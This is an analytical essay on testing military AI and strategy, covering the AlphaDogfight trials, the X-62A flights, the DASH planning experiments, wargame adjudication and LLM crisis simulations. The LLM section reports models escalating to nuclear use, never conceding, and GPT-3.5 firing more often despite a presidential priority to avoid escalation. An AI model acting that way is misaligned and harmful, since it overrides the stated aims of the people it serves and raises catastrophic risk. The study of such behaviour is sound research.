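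## Military strategy: wargames, simulators and battlefield results

A government can test a new clinic program by drawing lots to decide which districts get a clinic first, but it can't fight the same war twice to compare plans. How much this limits testing depends on the scale of the decision. Tactics concern a single fight, such as one between two aircraft. Campaign planning coordinates many fights, along with fuel, repairs and intelligence, over weeks or months. Grand strategy covers whether to fight, with which allies and for what purpose.

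| Level | Example | Time to a result | Can testers repeat it? | Is the result clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | A dogfight between two jets | Minutes | Yes, in a simulator and to some extent in the air | Usually |
| Campaign planning | Destroying a country's air defences | Weeks or months | Only in exercises and simulations | Partly, because a side can reach its objective at too high a cost |
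| Grand strategy | Whether to go to war | Years or decades | No | Often disputed |

### AlphaDogfight

The military test most like a closed game was the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in August 2020 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Programs from eight companies flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range, and the winner then fought a human pilot. One of DARPA's directors called dogfighting "a closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn very well, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

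*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers built a simulator that ran much faster than real time. They trained some of the practice opponents by self-play and rated them with the Elo system. The winning program, Falco, built by a small company, Heron Systems, had learned from billions of fights against a league of 102 programs, which made it less likely to be good against only one style of fighting. In the final it beat Lockheed Martin's program 16–4. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it scored 213 kills against other programs over the contest and lost 16 times.

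Falco then beat a pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and had watched Falco's earlier fights. He never got to fire a shot. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credits the win to Falco's aggressive and precise manoeuvres.

If Falco and its human opponent had been equally good, Falco would have had a 1-in-32 chance of winning all five fights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that Lockheed's program, which came second, also beat a graduate of the instructors' course 5–0, so luck probably doesn't explain these results. But fighter pilots have no world ranking, so nobody can say how close these opponents were to the best.

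The conditions are a bigger problem than the number of fights. Falco always had exact data on both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge was unrealistic. The organisers designed Banger's virtual-reality headset to show the same information, but a person has to read a display while a program receives the numbers directly. On the other hand, Banger did not have to endure the physical strain of hard turns.

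The aircraft did damage by keeping the opponent inside an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and 1 degree wide, not by firing guns. The cone is only about 52 feet across at its far end, roughly the length of an F-16, so the scoring rewarded very precise pointing.

The simulator also left out two safety rules from pilot training, which require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid gunshots from nearly head-on. Both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the simulator, but Banger said that years of following them had built habits that Falco could exploit. The rules wouldn't apply in war, so this was a real advantage. Even so, a pilot who had practised without them for a month might have done better.

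The result is fairly good evidence that Falco was better than a highly trained pilot at a gunfight between two simulated F-16s with perfect information. Most air combat is different because pilots usually try to fire missiles before they can see the enemy.

### From the simulator to the sky

DARPA next tested AI pilots in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. The first flights still used simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, also describes mismatches between simulation and real flight, which engineers tried to correct between flights.

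In September 2023, the AI-controlled X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, so the AI couldn't use the very close passes common in the simulator.

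DARPA did not disclose who won. Its programme manager said the question didn't capture the nuance of the tests, according to The Dallas Express. That is reasonable for a safety test. The AI started some fights at a disadvantage, and the pilots on board switched between different AI programs, as Defense News (2024) reports, so a single score would have been hard to interpret. But without a disclosed result, there is no public evidence of an AI beating a human pilot in a real aircraft.

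The AI also had help that no enemy would give it, because the two aircraft exchanged data the entire time, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, lists real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things missing from the X-62A's work up to then.

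In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler describes April 2026 tests in which an AI used live data from an infrared sensor to find its target.

| | Simulator, 2020 | Flights, 2023 | Flights, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Pilot wearing a headset | F-16 with a human pilot | T-38 training jet as a target |
| How the AI located it | Exact data from the simulator | Data exchanged between the aircraft | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |
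| Published result | 5–0 | None | 27 intercepts in eight flights |

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) is the company's own account of the 27 intercepts. Even if no attempt failed, the true failure rate could be about 10 per cent. An intercept is also easier than a dogfight, because the aircraft has to reach its target but not outfight it.

Engineers are using the flights to improve the simulators. The Aviationist (2026) reports that in separate tests of missile evasion, they adjusted the simulation to match how the aircraft had behaved, and could then test software updates within hours. This should make simulated results a better guide to real flights, but even a simulator that copies the aircraft perfectly relies on assumptions about what an enemy pilot will do.

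### Plans that stayed on paper

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, known as DASH, that compared AI tools with military staff at tasks such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. In the second, the staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

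The U.S. Department of War says the software is as accurate as the human staff. It also reports that tools from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to check the output of one tool. Generating plans this quickly is useful only if someone can also find the bad ones quickly.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the human plans. The human plans took about 19 minutes to produce.

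The Air Force ran the experiment and judged the plans, and it hopes to use such tools. Neither Henley's account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains how the judges decided which plans were valid, or states whether they knew which plans came from an AI.

The 97 per cent is also the figure for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent is for the human plans in general. If six equally good human teams had each written ten plans, and every plan had a 48 per cent chance of being valid, the best team would typically have reached nearly 70 per cent by luck alone. That is still far below 97, so choosing the best tool probably explains only part of the gap.

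The humans had other disadvantages. The organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, put them under time pressure and replaced the classified data they normally use with unclassified approximations. One participant had only two years of training. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company that made the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so its software could use them. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, pointed out most of these limits. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can absorb a new briefing and avoid basic errors better than stressed staff can, but it didn't compare the AI with the best planners working on familiar problems.

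It also didn't test whether the plans would succeed. The scenario was simulated, and neither account reports that anyone carried out a plan, even in a later exercise. Writing possible plans is just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing a plan that people can execute. Like a chess move that doesn't lose a piece, a valid plan avoids an obvious error, but another valid plan may be much better.

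### How a wargame decides who wins

Planners can compare two valid plans without fighting by playing them out in a wargame. Deciding what happens when the two sides meet is called adjudication. Some games use fixed rules. The players compare the forces' strengths, look up the odds in a table and roll dice, or a computer does the same. In other games, umpires, usually experienced officers, decide what would probably happen. They can deal with a trick that the rules didn't anticipate, but the result then depends on their opinions. Many games combine the two methods. The third DASH experiment used computer simulation, but its staff added the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

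Stratego's rules define which piece captures which, but a wargame's equivalent rules are estimates of what would happen in reality and can be wrong.

Suppose a commander can send 100 bombers on ten missions immediately or spend a week destroying the enemy's air defences first. If the defences shoot down 2 per cent of the bombers on each mission, about 82 will survive all ten. If they shoot down 10 per cent, about 35 will. Attacking immediately may be the better plan at the lower loss rate and a disaster at the higher one. The wargame's designers chose the loss rate before the first game, so playing it a million times won't show which rate is correct.

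An AI that trains on a million games of a wargame may become superhuman at it and still recommend the wrong plan for a real war. Winning shows skill at the designers' model of war, just as a high score in a business simulation shows skill at its designers' model of a market. A model of war can be good enough to be useful, but showing that requires separate evidence, such as a comparison of its predicted losses with losses in real battles.

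### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also used wargames to study how LLMs behave in a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same scenario to 48 teams of national security experts (214 people in all) and to three OpenAI models. The scenario began with a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. By the second of two rounds, an AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In each game, the model simulated a whole team, usually by writing out a discussion between six imaginary experts. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

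The researchers then compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 did not differ statistically significantly from the experts on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Agreement with experts is probably a poor measure of strategic skill, since GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the three models. In Go, the self-trained network also agreed with professionals less often than the network trained to imitate them, but it played better.

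Lamparth and colleagues designed the wargame to have no best action, and nothing a team did in the first round changed the second, so the game couldn't measure quality by who won. It tested behaviour, and some of the models' behaviour was worrying. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. Telling the models that every player was a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to their choices.

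*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a game that does have winners. In each of 21 games, totaling 329 turns, models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each of the three models played each of the others six times and itself once. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some scenarios had a deadline.

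| Model | Wins–losses without a deadline | With a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The overall ranking is weak evidence of who was best, because a player has a 19 per cent chance of winning at least eight games out of 12 against equal opponents. The evidence that deadlines mattered looks stronger. If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling in games with a deadline. But those games also had different scenarios, so, as Payne acknowledges, the study can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

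At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation that the game's random accidents raised to all-out war.

The rules help explain why escalation worked. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, and nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, but a player could use nuclear weapons repeatedly and still win.

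Different rules could reverse the ranking. If every nuclear strike carried a 5 per cent chance of a general war that both sides lost, a player who ordered ten strikes would have a 40 per cent chance of destroying its own country, and a cautious player might come first. Nobody knows which version is closer to reality, because no crisis between great powers has led to a nuclear strike. Payne notes that this record covers only 80 years and may be partly due to luck.

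No people played Payne's game, so its results can't show whether the models were better or worse than human leaders. They are more useful as a warning that a model that looks restrained in one scenario can become very aggressive in another, though newer models may behave differently.

### Why a war is a poor test

A real war is a poor test of a strategist, even though nobody has to guess how the enemy will react or how many bombers will get through. A country with five times as many aircraft as its enemy may win with the worse plan. There are too few wars for such differences to average out, and the enemy changes its methods during each one, so a tactic that worked in the first week may fail in the third. An enemy will also search for flaws, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo, but it may keep them secret. Governments keep many of the records secret, partly to protect methods they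 want to use again and partly to hide mistakes.

People may disagree about who won a war. A country can destroy an enemy's army but end up with a more hostile government next door, or lose most of the battles but keep its independence.

Precise numbers can mislead, as the US-Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 shows. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Human staff alone probably could not have matched that average of at least one target every 86 seconds. But the rate measures output, much as the number of plans per minute does.

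One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In a tally of targets struck, it would count the same as a strike that destroyed a missile launcher. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by late November, so outsiders couldn't check what role the AI had played.

Even a tally without such errors wouldn't show whether the campaign succeeded. That depends on whether the aim was to destroy missiles, stop a nuclear programme or bring down a government, and on what Iran does over the following years. Even if the campaign succeeded, a slower one against 100 well-chosen targets or a negotiated agreement might have achieved more.

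### What wargames can still show

Supporters of wargames can accept all this and reply that a game is still useful if it reveals a mistake that people can confirm in another way, even if it doesn't predict a war. For example, if a game shows that a plan needs more fuel than the available tankers can carry, anyone can check the arithmetic. Showing that a plan is good is much harder, because every important assumption in the game has to be right.

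Good evidence supports this reply at the level of tactics. In 1942, a Royal Navy unit in Liverpool used games on a marked floor to work out how German submarines were attacking convoys. The games suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships on the surface. The unit developed a manoeuvre to find them and taught it to escort commanders, who used it at sea. Convoy battles were frequent enough for the navy to learn from the results, although better radar, more aircraft and codebreaking also helped to reduce losses.

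In trials before the AlphaDogfight final, Heron's programs flew below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, Aviation Week reports. Heron worked on the problem before the final. In the last fight, Banger deliberately went low to exploit this weakness, but Falco didn't drop below the minimum.

The evidence is more mixed for whole campaigns. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side and sank 16 American ships with a surprise attack by missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and later restricted what he could do. The game exposed a possible weakness, but nobody can be sure real ships would have done as badly, and the losing side could learn little from it if the organisers overruled the result.

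A stricter test of an AI planner could use several wargames, built by groups that disagree about how modern war works. The AI and experienced staff would plan for the same scenarios with the same preparation time, and opposing teams would study both sets of plans for weaknesses without knowing who wrote them. If the AI's plans did better in nearly all the games, its advantage probably wouldn't depend on one designer's assumptions. The test wouldn't measure skill at grand strategy, because every scenario would start after the decision to fight.
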